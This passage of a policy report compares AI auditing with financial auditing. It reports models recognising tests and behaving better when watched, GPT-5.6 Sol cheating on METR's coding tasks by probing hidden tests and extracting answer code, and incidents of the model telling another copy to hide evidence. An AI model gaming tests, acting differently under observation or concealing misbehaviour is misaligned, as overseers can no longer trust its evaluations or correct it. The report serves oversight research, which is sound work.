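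Assessors can also carry a finding forward if its conditions still hold. METR, one of the four assessors that OpenAI signed up after the accord, had earlier concluded that further incremental development of models like GPT-5 was unlikely to pose the risk of a model automating AI research, or of one copying itself and operating outside anyone's control. When METR assessed GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, it measured the model's abilities and found a low-risk incremental improvement with no risk-critical changes to "affordances, architectures or training incentives", where affordances are what a model has the means to do. Carrying a finding forward saves work, but an outsider usually needs the developer's help to learn whether the training has changed.

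Auditors don't yet agree on how large a change should trigger a new review. An auditor who reviewed every edit to a model's instructions would never finish, but if only large changes triggered a review, a developer could relax a filter slightly ten times without one. To prevent this, an auditor could add small changes together, as accountants do with small errors.

### Monitoring between audits

Brundage and colleagues suggest examining each part of an AI company as often as that part tends to change. Governance would get a close review once or twice a year, and each training run, release or serious incident would trigger its own review. Software would continuously monitor the parts that change fastest, such as the AI system's settings and answers.

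For the bank's assistant, the software could compare the current settings with those the auditor examined. This would detect the search tool immediately, even if the assistant had not yet revealed anything. The software could also send the assistant test questions, in case the supplier changed the model without telling the bank.

Test questions will sometimes produce false alarms. Suppose the software picks 500 questions at random each night from a large set, the assistant normally gets 2 per cent wrong, and more than 16 wrong answers trigger an alert. Even if nothing changed, chance would trigger about nine alerts a year. If the error rate doubled, the software would raise an alert on the first night about 78 per cent of the time. The bank could wait for alerts on two consecutive nights, which would reduce false alarms to about one every four years, but it would then catch the doubled error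 rate within two nights only about 61 per cent of the time.

To avoid running one of the developer's own controls, the auditor could monitor only whether earlier findings still hold, and leave the developer to detect and stop harmful answers.

### Error and fraud

Monitoring works best when nobody is trying to evade it. Financial auditors distinguish error from fraud by intent. A clerk at the machine-tool maker who accidentally records the $3 million order in the wrong year has made an error, whereas a sales director who invents the order and persuades a friendly customer to confirm it has committed fraud.

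An auditor giving reasonable assurance must plan to find material misstatements caused by either error or fraud, but is more likely to miss fraud. If a clerk misdates a sale by mistake, the shipping papers still show the right date. A director committing fraud can forge those papers, order staff to bypass a control, and arrange a false reply to the auditor's letter to the customer. The evidence that would best reveal an error would then support the fraud.

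*Occupational Fraud 2026* (2026), from the Association of Certified Fraud Examiners, suggests that external auditors are rarely the first to discover fraud. Fraud examiners described 2,402 cases from 143 countries and territories. External auditors first detected about 2 per cent of them, although 83 per cent of the victims had external audits. Tips exposed 43 per cent of the cases, and more than half of the tips came from employees.

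The 2 per cent figure is a poor measure of what audits achieve. Each examiner reported only the largest case they had investigated in the period, and only if the investigation was complete and they were reasonably sure who committed the fraud. The survey therefore leaves out frauds that nobody discovered or that the prospect of an audit prevented. Most of the cases involved theft or corruption, and the median loss was $104,000, which would be immaterial in many companies' accounts. Only 6 per cent involved false financial statements, the kind of fraud auditors are mainly responsible for finding. The median loss in the cases that external auditors detected was more than three times the overall median.

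ACFE also found that organisations with audited accounts had a median loss of $100,000, compared with $150,000 for those without. Audits may have helped, but organisations that pay for them probably have other controls too.

A more important gap for AI auditors is that the survey includes only cases in which someone defrauded their own employer. A developer that hides bad test results to protect its share price is deceiving outsiders for the company's benefit, and the survey provides little evidence of how often an auditor would catch that. The number of tips in the survey is still a good reason to give AI developers' employees a safe way to contact the auditor.

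### Companies that mislead their auditors

In 2015 American regulators announced that Volkswagen had installed software in diesel cars that detected emissions tests and reduced pollution during them. On the road, the cars emitted up to 40 times the permitted amount of nitrogen oxides. Lawfare, a legal news site, uses the phrase "Volkswagen problem" in its summary of an interview with Miles Brundage about making safety evaluations resistant to deception.

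An AI developer could do much the same by giving the auditor a more cautious model than the one customers use. The auditor could check for this by sending the same prompts to both versions and comparing the patterns in their answers. A large difference would need an explanation. The auditor should buy some of its access to the public version anonymously, because a developer that recognized the auditor's requests could send those to the cautious model as well.

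A developer could also leave a dangerous model off the list it gives the auditor. Brundage and colleagues propose compute accounting, in which the auditor checks the company's records of how it used its computing power. Suppose a developer runs 100,000 chips for a 30-day month, or 72 million chip-hours. If its listed training runs and services for customers used 60 million, the auditor would ask about the other 12 million. The chips may have been idle or under repair, but they could also have trained an unlisted model. Compute accounting is the equivalent of counting the stock in a warehouse, but it is technically much harder and depends on usage records that the company could alter.

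If a company refuses access without a good reason, Brundage and colleagues want the auditor to draw an adverse inference, much as a financial auditor may qualify an opinion when a client withholds important evidence.

### Models that recognise tests

Volkswagen's engineers wrote the software that recognised the emissions test, but a language model can learn to recognise tests without anyone at the developer intending it, so an honest company could give its auditor misleading results. Financial auditing has no close counterpart to this problem, because a ledger contains the same entries whether or not an auditor is reading it. Staff may follow procedures more carefully during an audit, but the auditor can check records from before it began, whereas a new model has no earlier records to check.

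In *Stress Testing Deliberative Alignment for Anti-Scheming Training* (2025), Apollo Research and OpenAI trained OpenAI's o3 and o4-mini models to reason, before answering, about rules against covert actions, such as withholding important information from a user. Across 26 evaluations, o3's rate of covert actions fell from 13 per cent to 0.4 per cent. But the models' written reasoning often mentioned that they might be in a test. When the researchers altered that reasoning, a model took fewer covert actions if it believed it was being tested and more if it didn't.

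The training may have worked well, but the fall in covert actions isn't enough to tell how well. Suppose a model recognises 80 per cent of tests, and acts covertly in 0.1 per cent of those and 5 per cent of the rest. The evaluator would measure a covert action rate of about 1.1 per cent (0.8 × 0.1 + 0.2 × 5), but the rate in use would be 5 per cent if the model never mistook real work for a test.

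A model can also mistake real work for a test, as Anthropic's models did when they treated real companies' systems as part of an exercise. More realistic tests would be harder for a model to recognize, but training on many of them might make it more likely to make this mistake.

### Scoring a model that cheats

In June 2026, METR (2026) published an evaluation of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol whose score depended almost entirely on how the evaluators treated cheating. METR wanted to estimate the model's 50 per cent time horizon, which is how long a skilled person takes to do tasks that the model completes half the time. According to Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it*, the test had over 100 coding tasks that take people between a few minutes and a day.

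METR counts a model as cheating when it exploits a fault in the test environment or uses a method that the task forbids. In one task, GPT-5.6 Sol hid code in its draft answers to find out what the hidden tests would check. In another, it extracted source code that described the expected answer. METR detected a higher rate of cheating in GPT-5.6 Sol than in any other public model it had tested with the same software, though it thinks the wording of the instructions can affect the rate.

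Suppose a model attempts ten long tasks, solves three fairly, cheats on five and fails two. Its success rate is 30 per cent if the evaluator counts cheating as failure, 80 per cent if it counts as success, and 60 per cent (three of five) if the evaluator discards the tasks on which the model cheated. METR's estimates for GPT-5.6 Sol differed far more:

| Treatment of cheating | Estimated time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
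|---|---|---|
| Counts as failure (METR's usual method) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Discarded | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Counts as success | Over 270 hours | None given |

METR doesn't consider any of these figures a robust measurement. The highest is far beyond the longest tasks in the test, and discarding the attempts that involved cheating left no data for several of the most informative long tasks.

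The usual method of counting cheating as failure makes sense for a customer deciding how much work to give a model, because a program that has only learned to satisfy the tests may be useless. It is less suitable for measuring danger, because a model that breaks into a hidden test has shown some skill at hacking, and recording only a failure discards that evidence. An auditor should therefore report cheating separately and choose the scoring rule before seeing the results.

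METR still concluded that the model would not enable fully automated AI research, based partly on other benchmark scores that OpenAI had shared and on the general trend in AI abilities. This judgement is reasonable, but it relies on figures from the company being examined.

METR also learned from OpenAI about incidents in which the model had tried to conceal misbehaviour, including by instructing another copy of itself to hide the evidence. METR found it reassuring that OpenAI had caught and reported these incidents, because this suggested that the company would also catch something worse. METR would be more worried if a future model seemed to misbehave much less, since it might have learned to avoid detection.

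METR argues that a well-behaved model and a model that hides its misbehaviour can produce the same test results, so evaluators need another kind of evidence. METR praised OpenAI, among other things, for not training the model to make its written reasoning look acceptable, since that might have taught it to conceal its intentions. An auditor could check this against training records. METR says ordinary pre-release tests cannot rule out evasion, because doing so would require deep access to the developer's internal systems.

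### Four levels of assurance

Brundage and colleagues propose four AI Assurance Levels (AALs) to tell readers how much access an auditor had and what the auditor took on trust:

| Level | Access | Scope | Duration | Taken on trust |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1, limited | Answers and written reasoning from several versions of a model, with some filters off; a few internal documents | One system and the decisions about it | Weeks to a few months | Most of what the company says |
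| AAL-2, moderate | Part of the model's internal workings; samples of logs and training data; safety documents; interviews across several teams | One or more systems, and company practices more broadly | Months at least | That the samples are typical and the company isn't actively deceiving the auditor |
| AAL-3, high | All models, training data, staff and decisions, with continuous monitoring | All the company's activities | Several years | That the monitoring works and at least one auditor is honest and competent |
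| AAL-4, very high | Tamper-evident logs, checks of the chips themselves, and unannounced inspections by several teams | The whole company, including any hidden activity | Continuous | That nobody has an unknown way around the checks |

An auditor's chance of catching the team that released a model in June without asking the developer's safety committee depends on the assurance level. At AAL-1, the auditor would read the policy and probably believe that staff followed it. At AAL-2, the auditor would compare approvals with releases for a sample of models, which might not include the June one. An AAL-3 auditor sees every major release as it happens and should notice that this one had no approval. If the team had also removed the release from the logs, finding it might take an AAL-4 auditor, who would check what the company's chips had been running.

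In January 2026 Brundage and colleagues called AAL-1 the peak of current practice. They recommended it as the minimum for frontier AI, and AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the most advanced developers. They described the top two levels, AAL-3 and AAL-4, as not yet feasible, though elsewhere they called AAL-3 "very difficult" and only AAL-4 "infeasible". They roughly estimated that an AAL-1 audit would cost $300,000 to $600,000, an AAL-2 audit $1 million or more, and the higher levels several million dollars a year. These are small sums for a company that spends billions on computing, so secrecy and a shortage of qualified auditors are probably greater obstacles than cost.

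The levels correspond only loosely to those in accounting. Brundage and colleagues label AAL-1 "limited assurance", and their sample conclusion is worded negatively, as in accounting, saying that the auditor "found no evidence" of a certain danger. But an AAL-1 auditor attacks the model directly, whereas an accountant giving limited assurance mostly asks questions and compares figures. At AAL-2 the auditor can reach positive conclusions from direct evidence, as in reasonable assurance, but assumes that the company isn't actively deceiving anyone. An accountant giving reasonable assurance is not allowed to assume this, so AAL-3 is closer to reasonable assurance on this point. AAL-4 has no counterpart in accounting, and Brundage and colleagues borrowed the idea from the verification of arms control treaties.

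An accountant can give reasonable assurance on a single figure, but each AAL combines the auditor's confidence with the scope of the audit. An auditor who spent three weeks proving that one filter worked could be very confident in that result, yet the audit would still be only AAL-1. A report would be clearer if it stated the scope separately from the confidence in each conclusion.

METR's evaluation of GPT-5.6 Sol looks most like AAL-1, though METR didn't assign it a level. METR had access to both the final model and a version without its usual safeguards, along with the model's raw written reasoning and OpenAI's answers to a questionnaire. In return for sharing confidential information, OpenAI had the right to review METR's post before publication. METR warns readers not to treat the evaluation as formal oversight. In later agreements, OpenAI promises its four assessors access closer to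 AAL-2, but they would still need criteria to reach an AAL-2 conclusion about the company's practices.

Several of the researchers who proposed the levels work for METR, Apollo and Transluce, which would probably get more business if developers adopted the levels. A secure enclave is one way to protect secrets when auditors get deeper access. This hardware lets an auditor test a model without copying it and prevents the developer from seeing the tests. The non-profit OpenMined has tried this with Anthropic and the UK AI Security Institute, but only on small systems that were not in commercial use.

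### The case for narrower assessments

Developers have a different view of how much outsiders need to see. The Frontier Model Forum's *Third-Party Assessments* (2025) describes practices at its member companies, which include several frontier developers. It recommends giving assessors the minimum information necessary and protecting training data and model weights. It also says outside assessments should complement, not replace, a company's internal safety work, and it would let companies choose "the times and depths" most likely to produce useful results.

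According to the Frontier Model Forum, an assessment can serve three purposes. It can confirm the developer's own work, for example by repeating a test or checking whether the results support the conclusion. It can test the model's robustness with methods the assessor chooses, including attacks. It can also supplement the developer's staff with specialists, such as biologists who design a test for weapons knowledge.

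Suppose a developer reports that its model falls just below the limit for dangerous biological knowledge. An assessor could repeat that one test, try different wordings and check the scoring by hand. The assessor would need the model and the test materials, but not the company's payroll, chip records or board minutes. They might also find more errors than auditors who spent two days on the same result as part of a broad audit. The Forum suggests that confirming the developer's work may be enough for a model far below the limit, but that a model close to the limit might also need independent tests.

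Narrow assessments also suit a field with few qualified assessors, but the Forum acknowledges that such assessments have weaknesses. Assessors may be unable to repeat a test exactly because a model's answers vary and companies can't share everything. A review of documents shows how the developer meant its safeguards to work, which may differ from how they work in use, and the review may miss later changes.

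A narrow assessment can't find a problem outside its scope. For example, a developer might have a well-protected public model and a more capable internal one with fewer safeguards and access to the company's own code. Brundage and colleagues use the term "portfolio blindness" for the mistake of judging a company by its best-behaved system.

The Forum's report predates the AALs and doesn't cover general AI auditing, so it isn't a direct reply to proposals like them. Its argument for limited access is convincing when everyone agrees on the question and trusts the developer to provide the right material. The argument is much weaker when the question is whether the developer has left something out, because a developer that decides what material is necessary can withhold what the assessor would need to detect the omission.

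## Auditors' ethics codes and independence

An auditor who sees all the evidence may still soften a finding to keep a client, perhaps without noticing. Accountants, internal auditors, security specialists and lawyers have codes of ethics meant to prevent this, or at least to make it punishable. Many AI auditors come from outside these professions, and the rest come from all of them, so two people on the same audit may have quite different duties.

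### Five professional codes

The International Ethics Standards Board for Accountants (IESBA) writes a code that accounting bodies in many countries adopt or adapt. The Institute of Internal Auditors (IIA) includes ethical rules in its current standards, which took effect in January 2025. ISACA's code covers its members and certificate holders. ISC2, which runs the widely held CISSP security qualification, has a code of four short rules, called "canons".

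BNH.AI, the law firm that tested FakeFinder for bias, worked under the District of Columbia's rules for lawyers. Unlike most American states, the District lets nonlawyers become partners in a law firm if they agree to follow those rules. A data scientist could therefore be a partner in a firm like BNH.AI and would have the same duty as a lawyer to keep clients' secrets.

| Code | Main duty is to | Competence | Confidentiality | Conflicts of interest | Who enforces it |
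|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| IESBA | The public interest | Keep knowledge and skills current and work carefully | Keep secrets unless the client agrees to disclosure, or a law or professional duty permits it | Identify threats to independence, then deal with them or decline the work | National accounting bodies and regulators |
| IIA | The organisation, through its board | Do only work for which they have or can obtain the skills | Keep secrets unless a law or professional duty requires disclosure | Give no assurance on an activity they were responsible for in the past 12 months | The IIA, for members and certificate holders |
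| ISACA | Stakeholders, within the law | Accept only work they can reasonably expect to complete competently | Keep secrets unless a legal authority requires disclosure | Be objective; separate audit standards have more detail | ISACA, for members and certificate holders |
| ISC2 | Society first, then clients and employers | Give diligent and competent service | No separate canon | No separate canon, but act honourably and honestly | ISC2, which can withdraw a certificate |
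| D.C. lawyers' rules | The client | Have the legal knowledge and skill the matter needs | Keep secrets, with a few narrow exceptions | Take no conflicting clients without informed consent, and sometimes not even then | The D.C. Court of Appeals, which can disbar a lawyer |

All five codes require competence, but none specifies what an AI auditor needs to know. One rule in ISACA's code would help readers of AI audits by requiring members to disclose any significant fact they know if leaving it out might distort the reported results. Under that rule, an evaluator who tested a model only with its filters on would have to say so.

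The penalties also differ in strength. An accountant or lawyer who loses their licence can no longer sign company audits or practise law, but someone who loses an ISC2 certificate can still evaluate AI models, because that work requires no certificate. ISC2 also accepts complaints about incompetent service only from the client or employer, so a patient harmed by a careless evaluation of a hospital's AI system would have to complain on other grounds.

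### Threats and safeguards

IESBA's method doesn't depend on catching dishonest auditors. The accountant looks for circumstances that could bias their judgement, or appear to, and asks whether a reasonable and informed outsider would find them acceptable. If not, the accountant must remove the cause, apply a safeguard that reduces the threat enough, or decline the work. The code names five threats:

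- Self-interest: the auditor would gain from a particular result.
- Self-review: the auditor is judging their own earlier work.
- Advocacy: the auditor has promoted the client's position.
- Familiarity: the auditor is too close to the client to be sceptical.
- Intimidation: the client puts pressure on the auditor.

Suppose an evaluation firm earns $5 million a year, $2 million of it from one developer. In the spring, the developer pays the firm to help design a filter to block requests for weapons advice. In the autumn, the developer asks the firm to report publicly on whether the filter works. The firm will also need the developer's permission to test its next model.

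The fees create a self-interest threat, because losing this client would cost the firm 40 per cent of its income. Under the IESBA code, an accounting firm that gets more than 15 per cent of its fees from one listed audit client for five years in a row must normally resign. The evaluation firm could look for more clients and insist on full payment before it delivers its conclusion, so that the developer can't withhold payment if the report is critical.

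The firm's work on the filter creates a self-review threat. The firm could give the audit to staff who had no part in the design, but they would still be judging their colleagues' advice, and a failure of the filter would embarrass their employer. No safeguard within the firm seems strong enough, so another firm should test the filter.

An evaluator can help a developer without designing the fix. *Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations* (Kalkar, Chowdhury et al., 2026) suggests that evaluators describe the problem and the evidence that would show the company had fixed it. For example, an evaluator could report that a filter misses requests in Vietnamese and say which test it would have to pass. The developer's engineers, or a different consultant, would then decide how to change the filter.

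The need for future access creates both self-interest and intimidation threats. According to *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* (2026), developers decide who gets access to their models and in what form. A developer could intimidate an evaluator without openly threatening it, simply by inviting a different firm to test the next model. The evaluator can't remove this threat alone, but a contract could guarantee it access to the next two models whatever its report concludes, and allow it to say publicly if the developer broke that promise. An evaluator funded by donations would need the same protection, because it also depends on access.

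The firm would also face an advocacy threat if its director told lawmakers that the developer's filter was the best in the industry, and a familiarity threat if its evaluators spent months working beside the developer's safety team. Familiarity threats are becoming more likely because Anthropic and OpenAI committed in September 2026 to hosting "embedded" evaluators, who have access similar to an employee's and usually work in the developer's offices.

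Working closely with staff has advantages. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (Charnock, Williams and colleagues, 2026) describes a three-week pilot in which one METR employee tested Anthropic's monitoring of its internal agents. The evaluator found several previously unknown weaknesses, including one that let an agent's activity avoid all monitoring if someone changed a single setting. METR thought some of them would have been very hard to find without knowing Anthropic's systems in detail.

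Charnock and colleagues recommend that embedded assessments run continuously, which would presumably increase the familiarity threat. Evaluators could borrow a safeguard from American nuclear regulators, who station inspectors at power plants and move them to other plants after some years. Charnock and colleagues also recommend that evaluators control the text of their reports. The developer could remove sensitive information but not unfavourable findings, and the evaluator would say whether the removals affected the conclusions.

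### When duties conflict

The codes differ on what an auditor should do after learning something that people outside the contract need to know. Suppose an evaluator discovers that a developer's model broke into a small clinic's server during a test, and the developer refuses to tell the clinic, which might never find out without a warning.

An accountant who suspects that a client has broken the law must normally raise it with the client's managers first. If they do too little, the IESBA code allows the accountant to tell an appropriate authority, unless local law forbids it. The accountant could therefore report the break-in to a regulator but probably couldn't call the clinic. An internal auditor would go to the board, and could tell outsiders only if a law or professional duty required it. ISACA's members have even less freedom, because only a legal requirement overrides their duty of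 confidentiality.

A security specialist has the best case for warning the clinic, because ISC2 ranks its canons by priority and puts protecting society before serving the client. But the second canon requires members to act legally, and a specialist who broke a confidentiality agreement might have to defend a lawsuit without help from ISC2. A D.C. lawyer may reveal a client's secret to prevent a crime that is likely to cause death or serious injury. The theft of appointment records probably wouldn't qualify, and neither would the legal release of a dangerous model.

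Evaluators can avoid much of this by agreeing on exceptions before they start. Charnock and colleagues propose that evaluators take serious concerns to a senior safety employee, then to the board, and eventually to a government body. The contract should also allow the evaluator to warn anyone whose systems a test has damaged, perhaps after giving the developer two days to do it first.

Lawyers have a more basic conflict with public reporting. Attorney–client privilege lets clients withhold from court their confidential communications with lawyers about legal advice. The privilege belongs to the client, who usually loses it by showing the advice to outsiders. A company that hires a law firm to look for bias in its hiring tool can therefore learn about a problem without giving rejected applicants the firm's analysis to use in a lawsuit, though privilege doesn't protect the underlying facts.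 This protection may encourage companies to look for problems they would otherwise prefer not to find.

It does not help the applicants, who may never learn what the lawyers found. A D.C. lawyer may write an evaluation for outsiders to read, but needs the client's informed consent if the evaluation is likely to seriously harm the client. The client can therefore stop an unfavourable report. IQT Labs chose to publish what BNH.AI found, but another client could have kept the findings secret.

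The US Supreme Court distinguished auditors from lawyers in *United States v. Arthur Young* (1984), when it refused to give auditors' papers protection similar to that of lawyers' papers. The Court reasoned that a lawyer is the client's confidential adviser and advocate, whereas an auditor who certifies public accounts is a "public watchdog" whose ultimate loyalty is to creditors, shareholders and investors. A law firm can do excellent technical work on an AI audit, but someone with a duty to the report's readers should sign the conclusion.

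### Enron and the limits on consulting

In 2000 the energy company Enron paid its auditor, Arthur Andersen, about $25 million for the audit and $27 million for consulting and other work. Andersen had also taken over much of Enron's internal audit, so its staff could end up relying on their own colleagues' checks. In February 2001 Andersen's partners discussed whether to keep Enron as a client, noted that its fees could reach $100 million a year, and kept it. Andersen soon took one of its accounting specialists, Carl Bass, off Enron matters after Enron complained about his objections to its accounting.

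Enron admitted in November 2001 that it had overstated its profits by nearly $600 million over several years, and went bankrupt the following month. Its auditor, Arthur Andersen, had faced at least three of the threats listed in IESBA's ethics code: self-interest from the fees Enron paid it, self-review from doing Enron's internal audit work, and intimidation when Enron complained about Carl Bass, an Andersen partner.

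Congress responded with the Sarbanes–Oxley Act of 2002. A firm that audits a listed company's accounts may no longer keep that company's books, design its financial information systems, value its assets, act as its internal auditor or make management decisions for it. The firm may still provide some other services, such as tax advice, if the board's audit committee approves them first. The committee also hires the auditor and sets the fee, so managers can't easily dismiss an auditor they dislike. The partner in charge must rotate off the audit after five years, and the firm must wait a year before auditing a company that has hired its finance chief from the firm's audit team.

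The $25 million audit fee alone would have given Andersen a strong reason to please Enron, so the case doesn't prove that consulting corrupted the audit. Kinney, Palmrose and Scholz tested the argument more widely in 2004 by comparing auditors' fees with later corrections to companies' accounts. They found no clear link for two of the services that Congress had banned, systems design and internal audit, though companies that paid more for miscellaneous services corrected their accounts more often. The better argument for the ban is that auditors can't credibly judge their own work, because outsiders can't tell whether a particular auditor has judged it fairly.

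Sarbanes–Oxley doesn't apply to evaluations of AI models, but Kalkar and colleagues apply the same reasoning to them and would bar evaluators from selling advice or repairs to the companies they evaluate. Anthropic and the consulting firm Accenture already face this question. In September 2026 they partnered to spin out a practice for embedded evaluation, nine months after forming a business group to help Accenture's clients adopt Claude. A separate evaluation firm would reduce the conflict of interest, but how much depends on who owns it and whether Accenture profits when Claude sells well.

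### Opinion shopping

A company can also get a favourable result by choosing a lenient auditor. Lam and colleagues warn that very little stops AI auditors from winning clients by making their audits as easy as possible to pass. An auditor that adopts stricter independence rules than the law requires risks losing clients to competitors. Auditors in New York City therefore have a reason to follow only the minimum rules, whether or not those are enough. The result can be "audit-washing", in which a favourable audit distracts people from a harm or excuses it.

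Lam and colleagues work as both auditors and consultants, though not necessarily for the same clients.

Kalkar and colleagues explain that banks could use opinion shopping to get better credit ratings before the 2008 financial crisis. If one agency refused to give a bank's securities the top rating, the bank could hire another. Investors relied on these ratings, and many securities backed by risky mortgages collapsed in value when house prices fell.

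Shopping around for a favourable audit can work even if every auditor is honest. Suppose each auditor would mistakenly pass a faulty hiring tool 20 per cent of the time, and their mistakes are independent. A vendor that tries five auditors and publishes only the best result has a 67 per cent chance of a pass (1 − 0.8⁵), compared with 20 per cent for a vendor that uses one.

Disclosure would make it harder for developers to shop for a favorable auditor. An American listed company that changes its auditor must announce the change within four business days and describe any significant disagreements from the past two years, and the old auditor must state whether it agrees with that account. AI developers could publish every audit they commission, including those they end early. Brundage and colleagues recommend standard contract terms to prevent such shopping, along with mandatory disclosure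 of financial relationships between auditors and developers.

### Alternatives to payment by the auditee

Under either remedy, the developer still pays the auditor. Illinois passed a law in July 2026 that requires large frontier developers to retain an outside auditor every year from 2028. The auditor must be "financially independent" of the developer, though this presumably can't rule out the audit fee itself.

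Kalkar and colleagues propose a law requiring companies to pay fees into a fund, whose administrator would choose the evaluator, assign the work and pay for each completed stage whatever the conclusion. Neither developers nor evaluators would help to run the fund. Part of the money would go into a reserve for repeating tests and investigating incidents, and neither the companies nor the original evaluator could veto its use. Kalkar and colleagues work for evaluation organisations that might receive some of this money, though these organisations would also lose the freedom to negotiate their fees.

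The plan's precedents support parts of it better than the whole. Listed companies in the United States must pay a fee that funds the PCAOB, the audit regulator, but each company still hires and pays its own auditor. Drug companies pay fees that help fund government reviews of their products, but a public agency makes the decision. The closest match is a British rule that lets the Financial Conduct Authority appoint an expert to review a financial firm at the firm's expense, though the authority can also let the firm appoint the expert.

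Companies could set up a fund without waiting for a law. Tech Policy Press' *A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General Purpose AI* proposes that frontier developers pool money in an AI Assessment Fund, with the Frontier Model Forum gathering the founding members and providing the first capital. But the Forum is the developers' own association, and contributors to a voluntary fund can stop paying. Meta put an initial $130 million into a trust for its Oversight Board, which reviews the company's decisions about users' posts. The trust, rather than Meta, holds the board members' contracts, but the board still needs Meta to add money from time to time.

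A compulsory fund would remove the developer's power to reward a lenient evaluator. It would also make the fund's administrator a single powerful customer, and evaluators might start to design their tests to suit the administrator. This danger seems smaller, because the administrator has no product to sell. But developers could still cut off evaluators' access to models, so lawmakers would have to require developers to give them access.

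### Codes written for AI auditors

In December 2025, the AI Evaluator Forum, a group of organisations that test AI models, published AEF-1, a standard that sets minimum conditions for calling an evaluation independent. According to Kalkar and colleagues, one of its rules bars people from evaluating a company if they or their immediate family directly own shares in it. This rule is clear and an outsider could check it, unlike a general promise to be objective. But it wouldn't exclude someone with a large stake in a rival, who might gain from a harsh report. It also wouldn't help if the whole evaluating organisation depended on the company for money or access.

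Staff from Transluce and METR, both of which do assessments for OpenAI, helped write AEF-1. People from RAND, SecureBio and other evaluators spoke at the event where the forum released it. This suggests that the main evaluators support the standard, but neither helping to write it nor speaking at its launch commits an organisation to follow it. Evaluators have no licence to lose if they break AEF-1. Kalkar and colleagues wrote in November 2026 that no institution yet existed to accredit or certify AI evaluators.

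ForHumanity, a non-profit that trains and certifies AI auditors, has a code of ethics for them. The code borrows the main idea of Sarbanes–Oxley: a firm may prepare a client for an audit or carry out the audit, but not both. The evaluation firm that helped to design the filter would therefore have had to refuse the audit. ForHumanity can withdraw an auditor's certificate, but New York City's law doesn't require bias auditors to have one. Lam and colleagues noted in 2024 that the industry had not widely adopted independent bodies' audit criteria, including those that ForHumanity had written for the New York law. One of those colleagues, Shea Brown, had helped to write ForHumanity's criteria.

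AI auditors could have an enforceable ethics code without becoming accountants. In January 2025 the International Ethics Standards Board for Accountants (IESBA) issued ethics standards that both accountants and other practitioners can use when checking companies' sustainability reports. IESBA could write similar standards for AI audits, but regulators would still have to make them binding on auditors who don't belong to a professional body.

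### Independence and the shortage of experts

Strict independence rules would exclude many of the people who know most about frontier models. Kalkar and colleagues report that the pool of qualified evaluators is small and overlaps heavily with developers' staff and the evaluators they hire. They cite researchers at the Center for Democracy & Technology, who found "much cultural or social entanglement" between the two groups and warned that similar views about AI's dangers could create a "monoculture". For example, a team whose members all worry about biological weapons might never test whether a model gives tenants bad legal advice.

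The number of qualified auditors an independence rule excludes depends on how it defines a tie. Suppose 100 people can judge a difficult test of biological knowledge, and each of six developers has recently employed ten of them, with no overlap. Barring anyone with recent industry ties would leave 40 people for all six audits, while barring people only from auditing their own former employer would leave 90 for each. Some of the 90 might favour or resent a rival of their old employer, but the audit team could disclose this and have someone else check their work.

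Some ties are also easier to end than others. An evaluator can sell shares, and a firm that designed a filter can let another firm test it, so the field would lose little expertise if the rules on both were strict. But former employees can't undo their past jobs. Brundage and colleagues want cooling-off periods for people who move between developers and auditors in either direction. An engineer's knowledge of a developer's methods can become out of date within two years, so the one year that Sarbanes–Oxley uses seems a better starting point. The same period should apply to evaluators who leave to join a developer, since an evaluator who hopes for a job there may go easy on it.

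Financial auditors can also use experts who aren't fully independent. An auditor who can't value an oil field may consult a geologist, but must first consider whether the geologist is competent and objective, and remains responsible for the audit opinion. Similarly, an AI auditor could ask a biologist who used to work for the developer to explain a test, while someone with no ties to the developer chooses the evidence and signs the conclusion. This works only if the person who signs knows enough to notice a misleading explanation.

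Ideological ties are harder to deal with, because an evaluator can't give up an opinion about AI's dangers the way they could sell shares. Kalkar and colleagues accept that evaluators will have such opinions and ask only that evaluators not let them predetermine the findings. They admit that nobody yet knows how to measure this kind of conflict, but they recommend a method from forensic laboratories, which sometimes slip prepared cases into ordinary work to test examiners' skill. To test for bias in the same way, an oversight body could give two teams identical test results under different developers' names and see whether they reached the same conclusion.

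## Who sets the standards and checks the auditors

AI auditors have no oversight body that could test their work. Auditors of companies listed in the United States have the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB), which Congress created in the Sarbanes–Oxley Act of 2002 because accountants had until then mostly checked one another. In 2001, for example, Deloitte reviewed the quality controls of Arthur Andersen, Enron's auditor, and found them satisfactory. Andersen announced this result a month after Enron went bankrupt.

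### How the PCAOB works

The PCAOB is a private non-profit corporation, but it is overseen by the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the government agency that regulates stock markets. The SEC appoints the board's five members and can remove them, and the board's budget and rules need SEC approval.

A firm must register with the PCAOB before it audits a listed company or a brokerage. To register, it lists its clients, fees and accountants, describes its quality controls, and discloses any legal proceedings over its audits. To set an auditing standard, the board publishes a draft, takes comments, and then votes. The SEC then decides whether to approve the standard.

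The PCAOB inspects firms that audit more than 100 public companies every year and smaller ones once every three years, according to Thomson Reuters' *Preliminary Inspection Results Show Improvement for Large Audit Firms This Year* (2025). Inspectors choose some of a firm's audits, read the working papers and question the staff. If they picked the machine-tool maker's audit, they might ask why the auditor had accepted a customer's emailed reply without checking who sent it.

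The board can fine a firm, bar an individual from auditing listed companies, or revoke a firm's registration, which ends its business with those companies. The firm can appeal to the SEC. No one has comparable power over AI auditors.

### What the inspections find

The most closely watched result is the share of inspected audits in which the firm "had not obtained sufficient appropriate audit evidence to support its opinion(s)", in the board's words as quoted by CLS Blue Sky Blog's *Are the Big Four Auditors' PCAOB Inspection Results Too Good* (2026). These are the rates for the six largest firms in the 2025 inspections, from Flook (2026), in *Big Four Firms Show Significant Improvement in PCAOB Audit Inspection Results*:

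| Firm | Deficient audits |
|---|---|
| Deloitte | 5% |
| Ernst & Young | 5% |
| PricewaterhouseCoopers | 9% |
| KPMG | 13% |
| Grant Thornton | 33% |
| BDO | 34% |

The combined rate for the first four, known as the Big Four, was 8 per cent, down from 20 per cent in 2024 and 26 per cent in 2023. Inspectors found faults in a far higher share of brokerage audits, 66 per cent of those they examined in 2025, according to Bloomberg Government's *Majority of Brokerage Audits Flagged for Faults, Watchdog Says* (2026).

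A deficiency is a failure in the auditor's work, not an error in the company's accounts. If the machine-tool maker's auditor had never tested the sales around year-end, inspectors could report a deficiency even if every sale was recorded in the right year. The PCAOB (2026) makes this point in its report on Deloitte, which found such deficiencies in three of 64 audits.

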